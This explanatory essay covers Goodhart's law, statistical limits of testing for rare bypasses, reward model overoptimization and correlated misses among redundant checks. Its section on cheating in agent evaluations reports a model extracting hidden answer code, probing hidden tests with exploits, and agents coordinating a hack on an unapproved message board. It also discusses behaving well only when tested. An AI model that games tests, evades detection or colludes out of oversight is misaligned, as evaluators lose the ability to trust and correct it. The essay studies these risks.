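Fixing each fault as it appears helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for about 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and by its 130th, about 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear and fixing each of them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused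 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a lever has bypasses with a similar spread of rates, testers who find and close several of them have probably closed the most frequent ones, so the rest will probably take much longer to find.

Faster testing can sometimes solve the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't save time this way. Language models are easier to test in bulk because evaluators can run many copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

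Some engineers are less pessimistic about measuring reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The objection to claims of ultra-high reliability is that they need too much evidence, but more modest claims can often be supported.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

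The rule of three counts each trial as either clean or a failure. Researchers can learn more by measuring how close each trial came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to a given query shows a given behaviour. A query the model has always refused can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

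Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law they use, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast probability is therefore about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000, even though the evaluator may never have seen the behaviour.

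Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They tested it mainly on Claude models, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time.

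Those forecasts are useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, and an underestimate could encourage a developer to release an unsafe model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. A small evaluation set may not reach the extreme tail. For example, if a model misbehaves only after one exact password, the probabilities for ordinary queries might not reveal it.

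Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query, as judged by another language model. They show that checking a single answer can mislead. The most likely response from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

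Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

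The estimate is reliable only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this formally by mixing the two models, but a harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives may still not appear in a few hundred samples. The estimate will then usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and they acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes. They tested single questions on models that do not reason step by step before answering, so their results provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

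An estimate for one query may not hold even for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, another open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a particular harmful request harmfully. They then generated 25 rewrites of the request without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and the worst of them had a 19 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer. Even a million clean answers to the original wording would therefore have been weak evidence about other wordings of the request.

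### Bypasses that take several steps

A bypass can require a sequence of actions, such as finding an exam paper, copying it and working out the answers. Evaluators often test such a sequence in stages, starting the AI agent from a prepared state at each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what clean results at every stage imply about the whole task.

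Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their example from a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts, each being one try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is 169, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. The answer falls to 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

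If the chance of success is equal at every milestone, 40 clean trials are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8 per cent, because 0.912 to the power of 40 is 0.025. At that rate, an agent that must pass all four milestones in a row succeeds about once in 16,600 tries. Such a run could begin at 166 of the 169 attempts, so the chance of seeing one is about 1 per cent. An agent that keeps its progress is much more likely to succeed at the same rate, because its four successes can fall anywhere in the sequence.

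The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and stress that the tests don't check it. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step on 10 per cent of days, when a server is misconfigured, and at no step on the others. In trials spread over many days, it would succeed 10 per cent of the time at each of two steps. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing both, but the true chance is 10 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any route that skips a milestone, so a shortcut around the tested steps would not change the certified bound.

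### Targeted search

Testers can need far fewer clean trials if they search where a bypass is most likely instead of choosing trials at random. Suppose cheating occurs in 1 classroom in 1,000, but only among the 2 per cent of classrooms with the most unusual jumps in scores. Within that group the rate is 1 in 20, so an inspector needs 59 clean visits for 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 3,000 visits to classrooms chosen at random.

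Knowing how a program works can provide the same advantage. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which occur in about 0.6 per cent of uses. Automated reasoning proves that the program is safe for every smaller input, and the tester then samples only the rest, where each trial is about 175 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in particular regions of the input space, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. It requires a known distribution of inputs, and the reasoning software often can't handle complex arithmetic or loops.

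Red-teamers usually can't prove anything about most of a model's inputs, but they can adapt their attacks to its responses. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. With fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a search informative. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

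These percentages are invented. To estimate the 90 per cent, evaluators have to run the campaign against a model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. A campaign of a hundred connected attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the results of the earlier ones.

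A search can fail for reasons that more searching won't fix. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can miss a behaviour because it searches over the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before finding the best attack. In the classroom example, all 59 visits could be clean while a teacher elsewhere raises scores gradually enough to avoid any unusual jump.

Suppose a tester thinks a bypass is as likely to exist as not, and that if one exists, there is a one in five chance that the search can't reach it. However many searches come back clean, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.2, so the probability of a bypass drops from 50 per cent to no lower than about 17 per cent.

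## Why does a strong optimizer find the pathway the checks missed?

An optimizer that searches for high proxy scores may find a bypass that testers searched for and missed. It can do this without searching for bypasses, because using one raises the score. A strong optimizer is any process that searches very many possible actions and keeps those that score highest, such as the training of an AI model, or a school system in which thousands of teachers try different methods and copy whatever raises exam results.

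### A search through 100,000 actions

Suppose an honest action changes the proxy and the goal by the same amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One action in 10,000 also uses a bypass that nobody has measured, which adds 6 standard deviations to the proxy and nothing to the goal.

If testers examine 1,000 random actions, the formula for clean trials gives a 90 per cent chance that none uses the bypass. An optimizer then searches 100,000 actions and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. About 10 of those actions use the bypass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.995 per cent. The best action that doesn't use the bypass scores about 4.4 on average, while the best of ten that do scores about 7.5. The optimizer therefore almost always keeps an action that uses the bypass.

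The table gives the chance of including the bypass and the average gains for searches of different sizes.

| Actions searched | Chance that any uses the bypass | Proxy gain of the best honest action | Proxy gain of the chosen action | Goal gain of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 4.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

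A search of 10 actions almost never includes the bypass, so its proxy gain reflects a real gain in the goal, but a search of 10,000 includes the bypass more often than not. The goal gain peaks at about 2.9, for searches of around 1,000 actions, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. After a search of 100,000 actions, the goal gain is no larger than after a search of 10. The clean test still wasn't misleading about random actions, since a bypass that occurs once in 10,000 actions hardly matters when they are picked at random.

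These results depend on several assumptions. The bypass has to be large compared with ordinary variation. If it added 2 instead of 6, the best of the ten bypass actions would score about 3.5 and usually lose to the best honest one. Honest gains also have to follow a normal distribution. If they occasionally reached 10, the optimizer would find a real improvement more often. The model treats every action as a separate random draw, whereas real optimizers build on what has already worked. They may reach a bypass much sooner if partial versions of it also raise the score, or never reach it if no series of small improvements leads there. The model also assumes that the bypass does no damage. If it harmed the goal, as encainide and flecainide harmed patients, the chosen action could be worse than doing nothing.

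### Selection moves actions out of the tested range

Among the 1,000 actions that the testers examined, the highest score was probably about 3.2. The optimizer's choice scores about 7.5, so the testers had no data from anywhere near it. (Mediation tests have a similar limit in the common-support condition, because they cannot assess cases that have nothing comparable.)

Over the tested range, the proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with the goal across all actions is 0.998. But the share of actions that use the bypass rises steeply with the score:

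| Proxy score | Share of actions that use the bypass |
|---|---|
| Any | 0.01% |
| Above 3 | 7% |
| Above 4 | 76% |
| Above 5 | 99.7% |

Testers can use this by looking for a bypass among the highest-scoring actions, but only if they can recognise one. This can stop working once people use the inspections to decide which actions to keep.

### A filter leaves the bypasses it cannot detect

Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 use a bypass, and that a check detects nine of those ten. The state discards every action that fails the check. Somebody who picks a surviving action at random now has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a bypass, a tenfold drop. But an optimizer that searches 100,000 surviving actions will still have, on average, about 10 bypasses to choose from, and a 99.995 per cent chance of at least one. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the check would have to detect about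 99.95 per cent of the original bypasses.

The check has a 10 per cent chance of missing a bypass picked at random from the original set, but it misses all of those that the optimizer can still choose. For example, inspectors who look for altered answer sheets catch the teachers who alter them, but teachers who read out the answers keep their high scores, and other schools copy their methods.

The calculation assumes that the check misses the same bypasses every time. If it missed one in ten by chance, testers could catch most of the missed ones by running it again.

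### A reused holdout becomes part of the proxy

Officials who use a holdout exam to choose between programmes are also running a search. Suppose they try 20 programmes that have no effect, and the holdout measures each programme's gain with a standard error of 1 point. The best of the 20 will show a holdout gain of about 1.9 points on average, by chance. The holdout would have been a fair test of any one programme picked beforehand, but once officials choose the programme with the best holdout result, the holdout's errors influence the choice in the same way as the state exam's errors.

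The bias can be large even if each decision depends only slightly on the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who tries to predict a label of +1 or −1 from 10,000 attributes. The attributes are random noise and the labels are coin flips, so no method can be right more than 50 per cent of the time. She has 10,000 training records and a holdout of another 10,000. She measures each attribute's correlation with the label in the training records, then checks it on the holdout. She keeps an attribute only if both correlations have the same sign and are larger than a threshold. She then combines 500 of the attributes into one prediction rule and measures its accuracy on the same holdout.

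The rule is over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout, although it would do no better than chance on new records. The threshold equals one standard deviation of the chance correlations, so about 5 per cent of the attributes, or 500, pass both tests by luck. Each of these has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Adding all 500 together moves the total about 7.6 units towards the correct label, while random variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 22.4. That shift is large enough to produce the 63 per cent accuracy.

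Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a holdout by limiting what they learn about it. If a result is about the same on the training records and the holdout, the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, she gets the holdout value with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63 per cent. Analysts can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as their training and holdout results don't differ by more than the threshold too often.

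The guarantee covers error due to chance in which records ended up in the holdout. It assumes those records are independent draws from the population the analyst cares about, and it does not remove a distortion that affects the whole population, such as drilling that raises scores on both exams.

### When strong selection harms the goal

The selection model has a bypass of one fixed size. In practice the errors in a proxy vary, and recent mathematical work finds that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. The usual model is

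*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is the proxy, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. A distribution has a *light* tail if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, as it does for the normal distribution. It has a *heavy* tail if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 cases, and one above 100 occurs once in a million. A standard normal variable would exceed 10 less than once in 10²³ cases.

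In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies whose errors are independent of the goal. They prove that if the errors have a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores eventually leaves the goal no better than average, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. They also prove that the expected goal keeps rising if the errors have a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit.

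The selection model is a light-tailed case, since its error is always either 0 or 6 and is independent of the honest gain. Searching further eventually helps, because the optimizer starts choosing the best among many actions that all use the bypass. A search of a million actions yields an average goal gain of about 2.5, compared with 1.5 for a search of 100,000. But it takes more than 3 million actions to get back to the 2.9 that a search of 1,000 achieved. A correct theorem about unlimited selection can therefore be a poor guide to the searches people run.

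Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of the language model's answers have changed.

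If rewards have a heavy tail, a model can get an enormous reward with a tiny KL penalty. Under the 1/*x*³ rule, one answer in a trillion has a reward above 10,000. A model that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. By comparison, generating two answers and keeping the better one produces a divergence of 0.19. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training would find them. They think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together.

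A high correlation between proxy and goal is not enough to determine how much selection is safe. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how selective one can be before the proxy stops being a useful guide among the top candidates. With a correlation of 0.99 and heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select no fewer than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With the same 0.99 correlation but normally distributed errors, their approximation puts the limit at about one candidate in 50 billion.

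El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm that differed in how strongly they reacted to a user's answers. The users came to prefer whatever they had already seen, and the proxy understated this effect. The proxy's correlation with the goal was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal score of only 986, while another version had a goal score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a model with one adjustable setting.

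Strong selection can also be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a *benign* case in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the error an independent variance of 1, raising the selection threshold by 1 point raises the expected goal by about 0.8. The correlation fades because the selected candidates all score just above the threshold, so a high score no longer separates the better ones from the worse ones. A weak correlation among top scorers therefore doesn't prove that selection is doing damage.

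Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the goal. In the normal case, this changes the rate of improvement, but the outcome is still benign. The 0.8 falls to about 0.7 if the covariance between goal and error is 1, and rises to 1 if the covariance is −1. But they also construct a case where a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum.

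Dependence can cause trouble even with light tails, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose that classrooms' true gains are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Exam scores are perfectly accurate for classrooms with gains above 1 or below −1. For the ordinary classrooms in between, the exam has errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from an ordinary classroom with a lucky error than from an outstanding one. The classrooms with scores above 6 have an average true gain of only about 0.4, and no higher threshold can bring that average above 1, although the exam is unbiased at every level of true gain. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but very high scores increasingly favour the top of the ordinary range, so the average approaches 1.)

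*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from the earlier theorems that harmful outcomes are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, because whether they predict benign or harmful results depends on tails and dependence that nobody has measured for such systems. The second claim is easier to defend because, in the selection model, the breaking point depends on how common the bypass is and how much it is worth, and testers usually can't learn either from 1,000 clean trials.

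### Reward models in 2022 and since

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced such a turning point in an experiment with GPT-3 language models. They needed a goal they could measure cheaply, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies to predict which of two answers the gold model preferred.

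Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that its answers score higher. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-*n*, it followed the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

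where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* determines how soon the improvement reverses. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. That is a smaller step than it sounds, because *d* rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so their scores held up better.

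Gao and colleagues expected that the decline came mainly from answers moving outside the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. This is the same movement out of the tested range as in the selection model, although here no single rare action is responsible.

The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement because it treated the gold model's score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for systems that could.

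Two years later, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts and by searching directly for texts with extreme rewards. Most of the evidence suggested light tails, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result and they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score in the earlier experiment should not have fallen. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that answers that a reward model overrates also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy tails. The 2022 curves are good evidence that optimisation can go too far, but it is hard to predict where another system's score would peak without knowing which explanation is right.

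### Cheating in evaluations of current AI agents

Current AI agents use bypasses often enough to make some of their test results very hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard setup, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

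The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure would be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and too high if METR missed other cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

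METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to notice, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably detect more serious problems too. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. We would expect this from the filter example if developers kept removing only the faults they could detect. Fewer visible faults could also mean that a model had really improved, and METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle which is true. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

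Agents can also break rules together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, an AI platform, that OpenAI agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A system that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

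American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The laboratory reading was a proxy for the goal of cleaner exhaust on the road. Volkswagen installed software that monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, it made them less effective.

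In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group. In the laboratory, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat both met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. When measured with portable equipment on ordinary roads, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study generally stayed within the limit on the road, so real driving did not make the excess unavoidable.

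Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to fix the problems. California regulators tested the cars again the next year and found emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It had sold about 482,000 of the cars in the United States, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

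Volkswagen's engineers knew the test schedule and designed the software around it, so they didn't need a long search to find the bypass. But selection can favour the same behaviour without anybody planning it. If emission controls reduce fuel economy or performance, a design that uses them only in the laboratory will do as well on the emissions test as one that always uses them, and better on fuel economy or performance. It will do worse only on road emissions, which the official test did not include.

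The road tests exposed the software because they changed the conditions it used to recognise the official test. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it, because any bound from the rule of three would have applied only to cars on rollers.

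## Do many independent checks add up to strong assurance?

Every check on the teaching programme misses some bypasses, so the state might run several and rely on the combination. Suppose that it runs five checks and that each one misses 20 per cent of bypasses. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given bypass is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

That is 0.032 per cent, or about 1 bypass in 3,000. A single check that good would be very hard to build, but building five mediocre ones is feasible. Engineers call using several layers of protection *defence in depth*.

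Now suppose that 2 per cent of bypasses are invisible to all five checks. For example, every check might look only at pupils in the tested year, so that none of them registers the effect of keeping weak pupils out of that year. Each check still misses 20 per cent of bypasses on average, so it must miss slightly fewer of the other 98 per cent, about 18.4 per cent of them. The chance that all five miss is then

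0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁵ ≈ 0.0202

or about 2 per cent, which is 63 times the first figure. Nearly all of it comes from *shared misses*, bypasses that several checks fail to register for the same reason. However many checks of this kind the state adds, the figure will not fall below 2 per cent.

The difference matters most when an optimizer can search freely and keep whatever passes the checks. Suppose it finds 200 different bypasses. With independent misses, the chance that at least one of them passes all five checks is 6 per cent. With the shared misses, the chance is 98 per cent, and about 99 per cent of the bypasses that pass come from the invisible group.

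Testers could easily overlook this problem. If they plant 100 bypasses and compare the checks two at a time, both checks in a pair should miss about 5 bypasses, compared with 4 if the checks were independent. The difference is clear only when testers count the bypasses that all five checks missed, which should be about 2 instead of 0.03. Even then, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 is invisible. Also, testers can plant only the kinds of bypass they have thought of, and people who overlooked a route when designing the checks will probably overlook it again.

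### When some bypasses are harder to detect than others

The general result comes from research on software reliability. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analysed systems that run several versions of a program on the same input. An input that is difficult for one programmer is often difficult for others, so separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that the same mathematics applies to checks that look for faults.

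Let *θ* be the chance that a check misses a particular bypass, and let *m* be the average of *θ* over all bypasses. Two separate runs of the check both miss that bypass with probability *θ*². Averaging over all bypasses gives

P(both miss) = E[*θ*²] = *m*² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the chance that both checks would miss a bypass if they were independent. The variance cannot be negative, so two checks of the same kind can never do better than independent checks on average, and they match them only if every bypass is equally hard to detect. In the example with five checks, the variance is about 0.013, so a pair misses 4 + 1.3 = 5.3 per cent of bypasses.

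The two runs are independent for any particular bypass, but their results are dependent overall because nobody knows which bypass is present. If the first run misses the bypass, it is more likely to be one that is hard to detect, so the second run is more likely to miss it too.

For *k* checks of the same kind, the joint miss rate is E[*θᵏ*], which falls towards the share of bypasses with *θ* = 1 as *k* grows. Repeating a check therefore eventually catches the bypasses that it misses by chance, but not those that it always misses. Faults in real software vary widely in this respect. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs on which programs had failed, altered them slightly and ran the programs again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

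The value of *m* also depends on how the tester weights the bypasses. Littlewood and colleagues do the calculation twice, weighting each fault first by how common it is and then by how often it makes the program fail. They note that a procedure can be good at finding faults without making the program much more reliable. A strong optimizer picks from the bypasses that the checks miss, so an average over typical bypasses may be a poor guide to the ones it will use.

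### Checks that miss different bypasses

Littlewood and Miller extended the result to programs written by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). In the version for checks, let *θ* be the chance that one check misses a particular bypass and *φ* the chance that a different check misses it. Then

P(both miss) = E[*θ*] × E[*φ*] + Cov(*θ*, *φ*)

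The covariance is positive if the same bypasses tend to be hard for both checks to detect, and negative if bypasses that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two checks together are more likely to catch a bypass than independence would predict.

Suppose that half of all bypasses are leaks and half are drilling. A holdout exam with new questions in the usual format misses 10 per cent of leaks and 90 per cent of drilling, while inspectors who sit in on lessons miss 90 per cent of leaks and 10 per cent of drilling. Each check misses half of all bypasses. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 25 per cent, but they miss 9 per cent (0.1 × 0.9 for either kind). Two holdout exams would miss 41 per cent. The state therefore gains much more from adding inspectors than from adding a second exam, although inspectors alone miss just as many bypasses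 as an exam does.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight real faults from earlier projects in each of two programs. They asked 27 students to look for faults by reading the code and 36 others to do so by running tests. The table gives the share of faults that pairs of people would miss.

| Procedures | Program 1 | Program 2 |
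|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people run tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads, one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reads, one tests, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, 15 per cent of the readers and 94 per cent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of the readers and 28 per cent of the testers missed another. A pair made up of one reader and one tester therefore did better than it would have if their misses were independent. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive and the mixed pair did slightly worse than it would have under independence, but it still did better than two people using the same method.

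Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two runs of one procedure would miss as much as two runs of another, one run of each misses less than two runs of either. With more procedures that are equally good in this sense, it is best to spread the effort as evenly as possible. When procedures are not equally good, running an excellent one twice can be better than running it once and a poor one once.

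The experiment was small, and its design probably makes the combination look better than it is. The experimenters chose only faults that either method could in principle detect, so they excluded any fault invisible to both. The 17.9 per cent is a reasonable estimate for faults like those they planted, but it doesn't measure how many real faults both methods would always miss.

### An experiment with 27 programs

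A larger experiment tested independence directly. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. This would make software extremely reliable if the versions failed independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

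Knight and Leveson accepted each of the 27 programs only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 per cent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and the result was about 100 standard deviations from the expected number.

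Some students made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that apparently different errors could also cause programs to fail together, because some unusual inputs are difficult to handle in several parts of the problem.

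Bypass checks can miss the same things for the same two reasons. Two people might design checks that both ignore pupils who have left the school, or they might make different mistakes that both matter only for pupils who change schools during the year.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a small classroom exercise with inadequate testing. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments, by contrast, had produced very few identical faults.

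In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, a much lower rate than the critics had published for their own programs. The critics had also used students. They had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, so their results could not show that failures were independent. A later NASA study with 20 programs did test this and also rejected independence.

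These are good answers to the claim that the failures were really independent, but some other objections are stronger. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case. The task combines many conditions with OR, so a result is true if any of its conditions is true. An error in one condition then changes the result only if all the others are false. If that happens on 1 per cent of inputs, two programs whose internal errors are independent will still fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the errors become visible on the same inputs.

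Better development also seems to reduce shared faults. Bishop reports that a majority vote among three of the NASA programs reduced the failure rate, compared with a single program, by a factor of only 4 on average. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process and better programs, the factor was about 13. The critics were therefore probably right that the process matters, though they had no good evidence that it makes failures independent.

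Voting also improved reliability in the original experiment. Knight and Leveson report that a majority of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 1 per million, so anyone who had multiplied those rates would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 40. Knight and Leveson concluded that people should not rely on the method for extremely high reliability, not that nobody should use it.

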